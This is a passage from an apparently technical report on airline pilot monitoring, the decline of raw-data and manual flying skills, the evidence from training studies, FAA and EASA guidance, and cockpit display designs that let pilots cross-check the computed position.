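Observers' ratings from more than 15,000 flights worldwide show the same link between weak monitoring and mismanaged errors as the airline observations described earlier. Crews rated "poor" at monitoring before take-off averaged 2.1 mismanaged errors, while those rated "good" and "outstanding" each averaged 0.7. The guide warns that fatigue or overload could cause both the weak monitoring and the errors. It also says the changes airlines made after the FAA issued guidance on monitoring in 2003 had not been enough.

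### Callouts and anticipation

Many procedures require pilots to say aloud what they see, such as a new autopilot mode. A callout can correct a misunderstanding between the pilots, but only if one of them notices the change. Boeing research quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) found that 30 to 40 percent of mode changes went undetected, even though a green box briefly highlighted each new label.

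Pilots also leave out callouts. The Flight Safety Foundation's 2014 guide describes a study in which researchers observed 60 airline flights and recorded 899 deviations from good practice. Of these, 391 were in monitoring, or about 6.5 per flight. Most monitoring deviations were minor, but they included missed callouts during an unstable approach.

Correct callouts do not prevent every misunderstanding either. A position paper on airline training, published by the FAA, argues from expert judgement rather than measured effects that it is more important for pilots to understand what a mode will do and anticipate the next one than to call modes out.

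Cases from normal flights also show how anticipation can catch what a correct mode check misses, though not how often it does. AeroSafety World quotes a pilot who had confirmed the lateral and vertical modes before an approach but had not properly verified the rest of the approach in the FMS. The crew realised something was wrong when the aircraft stayed level after passing the waypoint where they expected to descend. On another flight, an observer saw a crew enter a new clearance in the FMS but leave the autopilot in heading mode. The aircraft flew through the new track and was 2.4 miles to the left of it when the crew noticed. A pilot waiting for the turn would probably have noticed sooner.

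The Flight Safety Foundation says that pilots should always be able to answer three questions: what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing it, and what they planned for it to do next. These questions help catch mode confusion, but a crew with a shifted map could answer all three correctly while flying two miles off the route. To test the position as well, a pilot can predict a raw reading, for example that the VOR should bear 040° at 15 miles when the aircraft reaches the next waypoint, and then compare it with the instrument.

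### Too busy to check

Cross-checks take attention away from flying, which can be fatal. In February 2005 a Cessna Citation business jet stalled on approach to Pueblo, Colorado, killing all eight people on board. According to the guide's summary of the NTSB investigation, the crew learned of a runway change but waited almost five minutes to discuss the new approach in detail. The NTSB concluded that this late briefing distracted them when they should have been watching the airspeed and clearing ice from the wings.

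The briefing was necessary, but the crew had time to do it earlier. The guide recommends briefing the approach before the descent and refusing complex or rushed clearances that the crew have not prepared for. Pilots can prepare raw-data checks at the same time. If they choose and identify the beacon in cruise, the later comparison takes only a few seconds. They can also work out one or two target heights in advance, so they don't have to multiply by 318 on final approach.

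A late runway change can make the beacon, course and heights the crew prepared for cross-checking useless. They then have to repeat the checks at the busiest time or fly an approach they haven't verified. If the controller can't give them more room, the safer choice is to decline the change or go around, although both take extra time and fuel.

### Checking by rote

A crew can also carry out every check and still miss an error. The guide quotes an A320 captain whose first officer had entered the wrong flap setting while updating the take-off data for a different runway. The captain questioned the setting during the checklist, but the first officer looked at the wrong data and confirmed it. The captain later admitted having "simply watched the data being loaded" and mistaken that for verification.

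The guide advises pilots to slow the check down by looking at a changed FMS entry for at least half a second and pointing at it if necessary. NTSB (2012), a safety alert on callouts, advises pilots to discuss callouts in the preflight briefing and to speak up about every discrepancy. These measures may help, but a longer look does not guarantee a prompt response. The NASA crews described earlier looked at a falling airspeed for more than a second at a time and still took almost two minutes to respond on the worst flight.

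Predicting a raw-data reading before taking it is probably a better defence than a routine callout such as "VOR checked", which can become a habit that requires no thought. The prediction gives the pilot something specific to compare, and a callout such as "Expecting 040 at 15, reading 046 at 15" lets the other pilot hear the disagreement. The second pilot should take the reading separately, since hearing "040" first may lead them to see 040. This procedure takes more effort than a routine callout, and a pilot who rarely works with raw bearings may not manage it quickly enough on a busy approach.

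## How raw-data skills fade and what training restores

Working out a position from a raw bearing and distance takes skill, and airline pilots now have little reason to practise it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) surveyed 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. All 16 had practised VOR navigation thoroughly in their early training, but none ever kept the skill sharp by flying by VOR without an FMS course. Only two sometimes flew with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

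Some flying skills last longer without practice than others. In a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues took as their starting point, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but their cognitive skills had declined significantly, including remembering the next step of a procedure, picturing the aircraft's position and calculating in their heads. US rules reflect this difference by letting a pilot go almost two years without flying and still fly alone under visual rules, but only six months under instrument rules.

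Airline pilots keep flying, but they supervise a computer that does much of the mental work. They may get enough practice by estimating the start of descent before the FMS shows it and comparing each new course with the chart. Casner and colleagues tested whether pilots in airline service had kept their skills.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, almost three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each flew a NASA simulator for about five hours around Memphis, where few had been before. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but did not give advice or point out errors.

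To test hand-eye skills, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route with the autopilot, by hand with the flight director, and by hand on raw data. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when a course pointer reached the end of its scale. On the raw-data approach, one of the 16 pilots let the localizer pointer reach the end of its scale, and two let the glide slope pointer do so. These pilots all noticed quickly and went around.

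The climb away from an abandoned approach was harder. Pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments on raw data, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director. The paper's text reverses the two conditions, but its table shows raw data as the worse one, which is more plausible. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills were mostly intact but somewhat rusty.

They then took away the FMS, and with it the map, and had the pilots fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach using VORs.

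| Task without the FMS | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the VOR station | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Fly to the station | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Keep to the assigned altitude | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Keep to the assigned speed | 0 of 32 (0%) |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Find the missed approach point | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Fly the missed approach heading | 6 of 16 (38%) |

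Only one pilot made none of these errors. The missed approach point is where a crew that cannot see the runway must climb away. Four pilots passed two miles or more east of it because they had not set the final course printed on the chart. Three others announced reaching it at least three miles too early or too late. The altitude errors averaged 4,686 feet because four pilots read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it.

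Nearly all the pilots could still operate the VOR equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, which the FMS and its map normally do for them. Casner told Inside Science, a science news service, that this tracking is "flat-out intellectual work."

The experiment has no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it shows that their navigation was weak but not how far it had declined. An unfamiliar airport and a silent second pilot also made the task harder than it would be on an airline flight, where the second pilot might well have noticed that the aircraft was not descending.

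### Noticing a fault without resolving it

The same pilots also faced three instrument failures with the automatic alerts switched off. In the first two, the altimeter or heading indicator on the pilot's own side was wrong, but others in the cockpit were correct. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong in the same way. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Response | Altimeter lagged | Heading skewed | All airspeeds wrong |
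|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading | 12 | 6 | – |
| Triggered the stall warning | – | – | 15 |

These results are the most relevant to raw-data awareness because the pilots had to work out which of several readings was wrong. Almost every pilot noticed a problem, but about a third did not visibly check the correct instrument across the cockpit. The true share who did not check it may be smaller, because the researchers counted a check only if the pilot mentioned it or turned their head. At least two pilots diagnosed the altimeter fault without doing either.

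All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their assigned altitude, but so did 7 of the 11 who checked them. With so few pilots, that difference could easily be due to chance. The 12 who strayed had followed the faulty altimeter and disregarded the flight director, which would have kept them closer to the assigned altitude. They needed to compare the altimeter with another before acting on it. Teaching them to prefer a basic instrument to a computed command would not have helped, because they had already done so.

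Every airspeed reading was wrong, so the pilots couldn't find a correct one by cross-checking. All but one of the pilots eventually worked out what had happened, but all but one also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column. Half of the pilots set it off no more than twice, and the other half set it off between 4 and 13 times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

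The experimenters also used thought probes, as in *Thoughts in Flight*. Pilots thought about something unrelated to the flight 20.0 percent of the time on autopilot, 11.7 percent when flying by hand with the flight director, and 6.9 percent on raw data. Flying on raw data therefore kept more of their thoughts on the flight, at least while they were doing it.

Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.83 for 16 pilots) and had more stall warnings (correlation 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots whose minds wander while the automation flies get less mental practice, and so lose more skill. But they measured mind wandering only in the simulator, where a pilot who was tired or uninterested that day could have both daydreamed more and navigated worse without having lost any skill over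 the years.

### Long-haul and short-haul crews

Studies of larger groups found clearer signs of decline in hand-flying. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), compared two groups at a large European airline. The 27 long-haul captains flew the Airbus A340 and had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days. The 30 short-haul first officers flew the smaller A320 and had averaged 16.6. The airline picked the pilots at random and scheduled the test as part of their duty, which removed most of the volunteer bias.

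The pilots approached Munich in the early morning after a simulated flight from the east. They had to abandon the first approach. On the second, the autopilot failed and they had no flight director, so they flew the ILS by hand using the raw deviations. Licensing standards allow a deviation of up to one dot on the display's scale. Seven of the 27 captains (26 percent) exceeded that limit, compared with 2 of the 30 first officers (7 percent).

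Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 times in 100, so the counts are only suggestive. The groups differed much more clearly in the size of their deviations. On a measure combining average error and variability, the captains' error was 2.5 times the first officers' on the localizer and 2.3 times on the glide slope.

The groups differed in more than practice. The captains were on average 20 years older than the first officers and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. Their last two simulator sessions had concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers' had reportedly included manual flying.

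In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected pilots on a manual raw-data ILS approach. They grouped the pilots by rank (captain or first officer) and fleet (long-haul or short-haul) so they could compare fleets within each rank. Fleet was the strongest predictor of performance, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total experience or time since flight school.

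Ebbatson had found much the same among pilots of highly automated airliners, in a 2009 thesis and a 2010 paper with Harris and colleagues. Haslbeck and colleagues report that hand-flying in the weeks before Ebbatson's test affected performance more than hours accumulated over a career.

Comparisons of fleets have given mixed results. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 US airline pilots fly five manoeuvres on raw data, without a briefing, flight director, map or automatic thrust. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 met the standard for an airline pilot's licence. Average grades ranged from below 2.4 for a holding pattern to 3.2 for take-off. The 12 wide-body pilots did not differ significantly from the 18 narrow-body pilots, even though narrow-body pilots take off and land far more often. With groups that small, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

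Before the test, all 30 pilots had agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an ILS approach and a missed approach on raw data alone. Pilots' own opinions are therefore a poor guide for an airline to whether they need practice.

### How hand skills can be both intact and eroded

Different error limits may explain why Casner and colleagues described skills as "mostly intact" while Haslbeck and colleagues described them as "eroded". Casner and colleagues counted an ILS error only when the pointer reached the end of its scale, usually two dots from the centre. Haslbeck and colleagues used the one-dot licensing limit and also measured smaller deviations. A pilot who strayed by a dot and a half would fail only in Haslbeck's study.

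Haslbeck and colleagues compared pilots who landed often with pilots who seldom did, whereas Casner and colleagues compared the same 16 pilots with and without automation. All 16 flew a large long-haul type, so a decline common to such crews would not have shown as a difference between groups. Their study also could not show whether raw-data practice helped, because only two of the pilots ever did any.

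Sixteen pilots are also too few to give a precise error rate, since two glide slope errors among them are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 38 percent. The volunteers may have been more skilled than average, and they knew they would be flying by hand, whereas the pilots at Munich lost their autopilot unexpectedly at the end of a night flight.

Measures of the aircraft's path can also miss part of the decline. Ebbatson analysed both the path and pilots' control movements, and found differences in handling that the path alone did not show.

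Most likely, airline pilots who seldom fly by hand can usually still land on raw data, but less accurately than pilots with recent practice. Their ability to navigate without the map has probably faded more. An ILS pointer shows directly which way to correct, so a pilot can follow it with little idea of where the aircraft is. To use a VOR bearing and distance, a pilot has to work out the aircraft's position from them. Pilots need this skill to catch a map shift, but neither the Haslbeck studies nor Ebbatson's tested it.

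### Flying on raw data

The obvious remedy is practice. Haslbeck and colleagues propose extra simulator sessions on manual flying, and rosters that mix short-haul with long-haul flights. The evidence comes from comparing pilots who had more recent practice with pilots who had less. This comparison makes a benefit likely, but the pilots who fly by hand most may already have been good at it. A stronger test would randomly assign some pilots to fly extra raw-data approaches and compare them with the rest months later.

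Casner and colleagues think that flying by hand with the flight director on probably does not maintain instrument-scanning skills. Eleven of their 16 pilots flew this way at least sometimes. Rosters that mix long- and short-haul flying may not solve the problem either, because a short-haul pilot can make 16 landings a month and follow the flight director on every one.

How often pilots need to practise is uncertain. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, proposes a training programme and estimates the interval with a forgetting curve,

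$$R(t) = R(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

where R(t) is the skill that remains after a time t without practice and λ is the rate of loss. Leonidov assumes that cognitive skill falls by 30 percent in four months, and sets the minimum acceptable level at 80 percent of the original. Then λ is −ln(0.7)/4, or 0.089 per month, and skill reaches the minimum after ln(1.25)/0.089, or 2.5 months.

The 30 percent figure has no good source. Leonidov credits it to Casner and colleagues, who tested each pilot only once and so could not have measured a decline over four months. The figure also strongly affects how long pilots could wait between sessions, which would be 5.5 months if they lost 15 percent in four months but only 1.3 months if they lost 50 percent. The formula is a reasonable way to organise the question, but an airline would have to retest its own pilots at different intervals to answer it.

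### Navigating without the map and diagnosing faults

Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice in navigation and in diagnosing faulty instruments, either in flight or in recurrent training, the periodic sessions that all airline pilots attend. They suggest that cheap computer-based simulators might be enough, which is plausible because these skills depend on thinking and very little on the feel of the controls. A pilot at a desktop computer could take a bearing of 006° and a distance of 20 miles and mark the position on a chart before uncovering the map display to check it.

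The pilots in the four-month study had all reached proficiency, yet their cognitive skills had declined significantly by the end. An annual session would therefore probably leave pilots out of practice for much of the year. However, the pilots in the study had stopped flying altogether, while airline pilots still see bearings, charts and procedures at work, which might slow the loss.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary training does not improve fault diagnosis. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument indications. They did no better than the others on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar faults, which pilots learn to recognise without learning a general method. A comparison of seven pilots with nine could miss a moderate benefit, and the pilots described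 their training from memory.

If that explanation is right, instructors should vary which reading is wrong between sessions so that pilots cannot succeed by remembering the previous answer.

### Training pilots to monitor

Several trials have tested whether training improves monitoring more generally, but Mumaw and colleagues found few strong ones among those published up to 2020. The best evidence came from a regional airline, where Holt, Boehm-Davis and Hansberger (2001) trained one fleet to brief a plan for monitoring, discuss it, speak up about problems and resolve them. The airline wrote these steps into the fleet's normal procedures and manuals. A second fleet received standard teamwork training.

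After a year, the first fleet did better on several items in simulator evaluations and in checks on airline flights. The crews used the new procedures throughout that year, so the result does not show how long the effect of a course alone would last. The fleets may also have differed in other ways. The work took four years. In a shorter follow-up at a major airline, crews who learned the same steps as a separate technique, without changes to their procedures, did worse than crews with standard training. Adding a course on monitoring may therefore not help, even if its content is sound.

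A European project called ESSAI trained eight two-pilot crews with a video course, a classroom exercise and two simulator flights, each followed by a detailed debriefing. Eight other crews had their usual simulator training. Observers scored how well each crew noticed, understood and anticipated about 20 events. Only the trained crews improved. But the final test came right after the training, and Mumaw and colleagues don't describe a later one.

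Cheaper training may work too. Robinson (2000) gave crews one day of classroom training in planning, briefing and catching errors. In a later simulator session, observers rated the eight trained crews at 96 percent for anticipating what would happen next, compared with 76 percent for 35 untrained crews. Few details of that study are available. In Kearns (2011), private pilots who watched videos of a flight and imagined flying it gained as much situation awareness as pilots who flew it in a simple simulator.

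Training can change pilots' behaviour without improving their flying. Potter (2011) used a short web course to teach 11 helicopter pilots to call out when they were 500, 200 and 100 feet from their target altitude. They made more calls than 11 untrained pilots, but they overshot their altitudes just as often and by just as much. Training pilots to call "VOR checked" could have the same outcome.

These trials measured general awareness, communication or altitude-keeping. A crew could improve on all of them and still accept a shifted map.

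### Copying an expert's gaze

Bellenkes (1999) tried to teach less experienced pilots to scan the instruments as an expert does by cueing them to follow an expert's scan. The pilots did not control the aircraft any better, and they stopped using the scan when the cues disappeared.

In a follow-up, Bellenkes taught people with no flying experience how an aircraft responds to its controls and how the instruments relate to one another. They did much better than the more experienced pilots in the earlier experiments. The two groups were tested in separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that experts look in the right places because they know what they need to find out.

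Froger and colleagues (2018) tried to train people not to look at any one display for more than two seconds. In one version of the training, the display went blank when the time was up. A day later, people trained this way broke the rule less often than an untrained group, but they performed no better on the tasks. The tasks were much simpler than those on an airliner's flight deck.

Eye tracking may be more useful in a debriefing. Ryffel and colleagues (2019) tried it with 22 pilots in a simulator and six in flight, and the pilots thought it could help instructors. The study did not measure whether it improved performance. An instructor could use the recording to show that a pilot had never looked at the VOR bearing, then ask what the pilot had expected it to be. Mumaw and colleagues would rather use gaze data in this way, to learn what a pilot considers relevant, than teach a fixed scan.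 They found no trial up to 2020 that tested whether eye tracking made training more effective.

### What the FAA and EASA ask of airlines

American guidance goes further than European guidance in encouraging manual flight. The FAA's advisory circular on flight path management, AC 120-123, dates from November 2022, and the FAA lists it as active. It is not binding, but other rules require some of the training it describes. The FAA wants airlines to permit and encourage manual flying on passenger flights, including occasional whole departures and arrivals, and potentially an entire flight. It also wants pilots to practise with different combinations of autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust, including all three off.

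The FAA advises against monthly quotas for manual flying unless scientific evidence supports them. This is sensible because little is known about the right interval, but it leaves each airline to decide how much manual flying is enough. The FAA also asks airlines to ensure pilots in augmented crews, who take turns resting on long flights, get regular time at the controls.

The FAA recommends that simulator training include surprises as well as the standard exercises, which pilots know in advance. One example is a hand-flown visual approach from 20 miles out, without flight directors, automatic thrust or guidance from the controller. Another is a raw-data ILS approach with an engine out. Training should also cover sensor failures that affect the automation, including partial failures and situations for which no checklist exists. Pilots should learn rules of thumb for spotting an unreasonable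 input or result. If they find one when time is short, they should fall back on a simpler, more conservative plan.

The FAA's description of raw-data flying includes navigating without the moving map, but none of the combinations it suggests for airline flights does. A pilot could therefore work through the whole list with the map on, practising hand-flying but not position-finding, which Casner's pilots found hardest.

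EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) revises a 2013 bulletin and is non-binding. It encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, when feasible, on normal flights. European policies range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. EASA calls for a careful assessment of the conditions before manual flight, and notes that the FAA's circular suggests extensive manual flight in normal operations. The bulletin covers manual flying in general but does not mention raw data or navigation without the map.

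### Is practice on passenger flights worth the risk?

When a pilot practices hand-flying on a passenger flight, that day's passengers gain nothing from it and may be slightly less safe. A pilot flying by hand has less attention for the radio and other traffic, and the second pilot has more to watch. Casner's results give this objection some support. During the arrival, pilots missed 1 of 48 altitude assignments on autopilot, compared with 5 of 48 in each of the two hand-flown conditions. The difference was not statistically significant, but the average miss was more than 700 feet, and controllers often separate aircraft by only 1,000 feet.

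The case for accepting some risk is that a pilot who never practises flying on raw data will have to do it for the first time when the automation has failed, perhaps at night and in bad weather. Practising in good conditions is much safer because the crew can switch the autopilot back on.

The FAA and EASA therefore both attach conditions to manual flying. Both ask crews to consider the weather, traffic, workload, their own experience and the demands of the procedure, and the FAA adds terrain, time of day, fatigue and the condition of the aircraft. Both accept that some airspace requires the autopilot for precision. The FAA leaves the decision on each flight to the captain and warns against blanket rules such as never flying by hand at night. EASA wants airlines to write the conditions into their manuals and to use recorded flight data to check whether manual flying leads to more or larger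 deviations. An airline that checked its data this way could tighten its policy before a problem became serious.

These conditions limit practice most for long-haul pilots, who need it most. A long-haul captain who makes 3.4 landings every 30 days makes about 41 a year. Assuming one in five takes place in suitable conditions, the captain could fly about eight raw-data approaches a year, while a short-haul first officer who makes 16.6 landings every 30 days could fly about 40. Long-haul pilots will therefore depend more on the simulator.

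The risk is much smaller for the mental part of raw-data flying, because pilots can practise it with the autopilot on. During quiet periods of cruise, one pilot could work out the aircraft's position from a VOR and DME before looking at the map, while the other watched the flight path. This would exercise the skill that was weakest in Casner's study. It is unknown whether it would preserve the skill. Casner and colleagues called for research on that question, and doubted whether people can become much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails.

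## Displays that keep the underlying data visible

Pilots learn in training to work out their position mentally from raw data and compare it with the map. Display designers can make that comparison easier by drawing both positions on the same screen, so that an error appears as a gap between two symbols. This is difficult to do without making the map less useful.

### What integration helps and what it hides

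The usual guide for such decisions is a rule from *Proximity compatibility principle* (1995), by Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell. Designers should place readings close together if the pilot needs them for the same mental task. "Close" can mean near each other on the panel, alike in colour, or parts of a single object. For example, an attitude indicator shows pitch and bank with one moving horizon because a pilot needs both to fly a level turn.

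*Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (Andre and Wickens, 1989) also states the second half of the rule, that a pilot who needs one reading on its own will do better if it is separate from the others. An earlier paper, *Proximity Compatibility and the Object Display*, predicts that merging readings into one object will help people combine them but disrupt attention to the individual parts. The aircraft symbol on a navigation display is an extreme case. A pilot can't pick out the DME distance in it because the FMS has already merged that distance into the position estimate.

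Andre and Wickens tested the rule in three experiments with indicators of an aircraft's stability. People either combined several indicators to predict whether the aircraft would stall or recalled the value of one. Colour had the effect the rule predicts, but closeness on the screen did not. Performance in both tasks depended most on how close the relevant indicators were to irrelevant ones. Moving a raw bearing next to the map may therefore achieve little if it ends up among weather, traffic and waypoint names.

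To check the map, the pilot needs both kinds of attention. The pilot has to read the bearing on its own and then compare it with the map, and Andre and Wickens classify comparison as a combining task. The bearing and the map should therefore be close together but easy to tell apart.

Combining measurements in one display does not always make people more vulnerable to bad sensors. Ecological interface design, which comes from process control, shows how measurements are related so that operators can see whether the readings are consistent. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually increased the noise in some sensors of a simulated industrial plant. At every noise level, people using the ecological display reached their targets faster and controlled the plant more steadily than people using another display.

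That result counts against a general claim that integrated displays hide faults. But noise scatters readings on both sides of the true value, while a faulty beacon or a spoofer shifts them in one direction. If ten readings have independent random errors of 1 mile, their average is off by about 0.3 miles. If all ten are 2 miles too far east, the average is off by the same 2 miles. An ecological display also shows how measurements relate to each other, so a false one may break the pattern, whereas an ordinary map shows only the result of combining them.

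### NASA's autoland experiment

In *Comparison of Pilots' Situational Awareness While Monitoring Autoland Approaches*, Kramer and Busquets (2000) tested whether pilots notice an error in the computed position sooner when the display also shows independent evidence of where the runway is. Eight airline pilots, averaging 8,338 flight hours, each sat alone in a NASA simulator and monitored automatic approaches. Each approach lasted about 2 minutes 55 seconds and ended with a short straight segment of 1.7 nautical miles to one of two parallel runways. The researchers added turbulence so that small deviations would not stand out.

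The pilots pressed one button, "CONCERNED," when they noticed something abnormal and another, "TOGA," when they would have disconnected the autopilot and taken over. Each pilot used four display setups, two of which included a head-up display, a see-through screen that places flight symbols over the view ahead.

| Display | Weather | How the pilot saw the runway's true place | Width of view |
|---|---|---|---|
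| Conventional head-up | Clear | By looking outside | 40° |
| Enhanced head-up | Poor visibility | Green outline on the head-up display | 40° |
| Embedded | Poor visibility | Magenta outline in the main flight display | 40°, shrunk to fit |
| Pictorial | Poor visibility | Magenta outline in a large picture of the scene ahead | 62° |

In poor visibility, the runway outline came from a simulated sensor that could detect the runway's edges in any weather. The outline did not depend on the navigation system, which computed the runway's position separately. The pictorial display also drew the planned path as a tunnel through the air.

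The researchers introduced a different problem in each type of abnormal run. In the navigation-error runs, they shifted the computed position sideways by 75 or 300 feet, so the autopilot headed for one place while the sensor showed the runway in another.

| Planted problem | Difference in how soon pilots noticed or reacted |
|---|---|
| 75-foot navigation error | Noticed about 30 seconds sooner with the pictorial display than with either head-up display |
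| 300-foot navigation error | Noticed about 13 seconds sooner with the pictorial and embedded displays than with the head-up displays |
| Autopilot weaving above and below the glide slope | Noticed 3.6 seconds later with the embedded display than with the others |
| Loss of the localizer signal | Reacted 1.9 seconds sooner with the embedded display than with the conventional one |
| Autopilot not following the flight director | No significant difference |
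| Flight director disagreeing with the raw data | No significant difference |
| Another aircraft entering the runway | No significant difference |

The 30 seconds matter because the aircraft descended about 373 feet in that time. The error was also hard to see because, from the start of the straight segment, a gap of 75 feet at the runway spans only about 0.4 degrees of the pilot's view. Pilots pressed the TOGA button about 23 seconds sooner with the pictorial display than with the head-up displays.

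Kramer and Busquets think the pictorial display's wider view probably explains the result for the 75-foot error. But the embedded display showed the same 40° view as the head-up displays, only smaller, and pilots still noticed the error about 25 seconds sooner with it. *Spatial Awareness Comparisons Between Large-Screen, Integrated Pictorial Displays and Conventional EFIS Displays* (Parrish, Busquets and colleagues, 1994), NASA's forerunner study, also casts doubt on the explanation. In it, 16 airline pilots flew similar approaches by hand, and pictorial displays 40° and 70° wide gave equivalent objective results.

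Kramer and Busquets offer an explanation for the 300-foot error that fits both cases better. The pictorial and embedded displays let pilots keep their eyes on the panel, while the head-up displays made them divide their attention between the panel and the view ahead. The magenta outline was also easier to tell apart from the other symbols than a green outline on an all-green head-up display. The timing supports this explanation, since pilots using the pictorial display noticed both errors about 114 seconds into the approach, although one was four times as large as the other. The size of the error seems to have mattered less than when they looked at the runway.

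The enhanced head-up display drew the sensed runway in the same view as the flight guidance, yet pilots noticed navigation errors no sooner than with the conventional display. Showing independent evidence in the same view therefore isn't enough on its own. One reason may be that the display outlined the computed runway only in the last 300 feet of the descent. Until then, pilots had to compare the sensed runway with the guidance symbols. However, the conventional display was tested in clear weather, so pilots using the enhanced display in poor visibility did about as well as pilots who could see the real runway.

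### Why this is not a case for less integration

Pilots noticed position errors fastest with the pictorial display, which combined more information into one picture than any of the others. This suggests that integration itself does not make such errors hard to notice. The important feature was the sensor, which Parrish and colleagues' pictorial displays lacked. On those displays, a false position would have moved the tunnel, the runway and the surrounding scene together, and the picture would still have looked right.

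The experiment supports keeping the integrated map and adding a second reading that can contradict it. Without the map, pilots would again have to work out their position from separate dials, and they would have less to compare the result with.

The autopilot problem shows the drawback of putting too much into one frame. The aircraft's weaving was harder to see in the embedded display's small picture. Pilots also took 5.2 seconds longer to press TOGA (takeoff/go-around), which corresponds to about 60 feet of height.

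### What the experiment leaves open

The conflict between the flight director and raw data is the most relevant to this report, and the type of display made no clear difference to how quickly pilots detected it. Over 35 seconds, the researchers fed a growing error into the flight director until it was guiding the aircraft 477 feet to one side, and the autopilot followed. The raw deviation on every display showed the error. If the type of display had no effect, differences in detection time at least as large as those observed would still arise by chance more than a third of the time (p = 0.377).

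The published analysis also limits how large the differences could have been. The sum of squares for the display effect is 45.19, and each display's average comes from eight pilots, so the four averages lay within about 3.4 seconds of one another:

$$2\sqrt{\frac{45.19/8}{2}} \approx 3.4 \text{ seconds}$$

The margin of error for any pair is about 4 seconds, so a small benefit is possible, but not one close to the 30 seconds for the navigation error. The pictorial display may help mainly by adding evidence that pilots would otherwise have to look for elsewhere. That would explain the difference, since all four displays already showed the raw deviation beside the guidance.

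The pilots were also prepared for the problems, so the times show how quickly pilots can recognise an error they are looking for. On the first day, the researchers showed them every type of planted problem on every display, apart from one surprise test. In the typical second-day session described in the report, 13 of the 17 ordinary runs with each display contained a problem.

The pictorial display did less well in the surprise test. The researchers introduced three problems in quick succession, blanked the screen and asked the pilots what had happened. Both pilots using the pictorial display missed the conflict between the autopilot and the flight director. The test proves little because it had only two pilots per display, but it was the only part of the experiment that the pilots had not rehearsed.

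Pilots strongly preferred the pictorial display. One praised the tunnel because it "reduces the amount of crosschecking required of the raw data". This saves work on a normal flight, but if the tunnel is drawn from a false position, the pilot is more likely to skip the check that would reveal the error.

### Raw bearings over the map

An airline aircraft has no sensor like the one in NASA's simulator, but it can use radio beacons in a similar way. The navigation display could draw a line from a VOR's symbol along the bearing the receiver measures. If the map is right, the line passes through the aircraft symbol. In the earlier example, where the VOR is 20 miles ahead and the measured bearing is 6° off the expected one, the line would miss the aircraft symbol by about 2.1 miles. An arc at the DME distance, corrected for the aircraft's height, would show an error along the track.

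The gap is easy to see only when the map is set to a short range. If the screen has 12 centimetres between the aircraft symbol and the top of the map, a 2.1-mile gap is 1.3 centimetres wide at a range of 20 miles. At 160 miles it is 1.6 millimetres, about the thickness of the symbol's lines. A pilot planning ahead on a long range could miss it, so the display might have to enlarge the gap or show its size as a number.

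A thin line also suggests more precision than a VOR has. A wedge extending 2° to either side would show pilots which disagreements are ordinary, and a bearing that was off by 6° would still leave the aircraft symbol outside it. Without the wedge, pilots would see small, harmless gaps between the symbol and the line on most flights and might stop paying attention to them.

The map would also need to mark the beacons the FMS is using. At Addis Ababa, a bearing line from the faulty VOR would have passed close to the aircraft symbol and seemed to confirm its position, because both relied on the same VOR. A line from the direction finder would have shown the conflict, though the crew would still have had reason to doubt it.

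The NASA experiment indirectly supports such an overlay, since two runway outlines are easier to compare than a line and a symbol. However, the overlay would add clutter to the map. Showing it only when the pilot asks would reduce the clutter, but a pilot who trusts the map has little reason to ask. A reasonable compromise would be to show it automatically and briefly before the descent, when the crew have time to look.

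### Showing the source and its uncertainty

Pilots can choose a better way to check a computed result if they know where it comes from. On early digital flight decks, the two pilots' systems did not share data unless a pilot set them to. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues report in *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents* that software on newer flight decks often switches data sources without notifying the crew.

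Sherry and Donnelly (2019), in *Design of a Display for Alerting Cockpit Automation Function Configuration Changes*, propose a page that would show when the automation's configuration changes. The page covers the source of the automation's targets and commands, not the source of the position. Lateral guidance, vertical guidance, the autopilot and the autothrottle can each be on or off, which gives 16 combinations. Pilots have to work out the current combination from indications around the cockpit. The proposed page would appear when the combination changes and flash the affected part for three seconds if no pilot had made the change.

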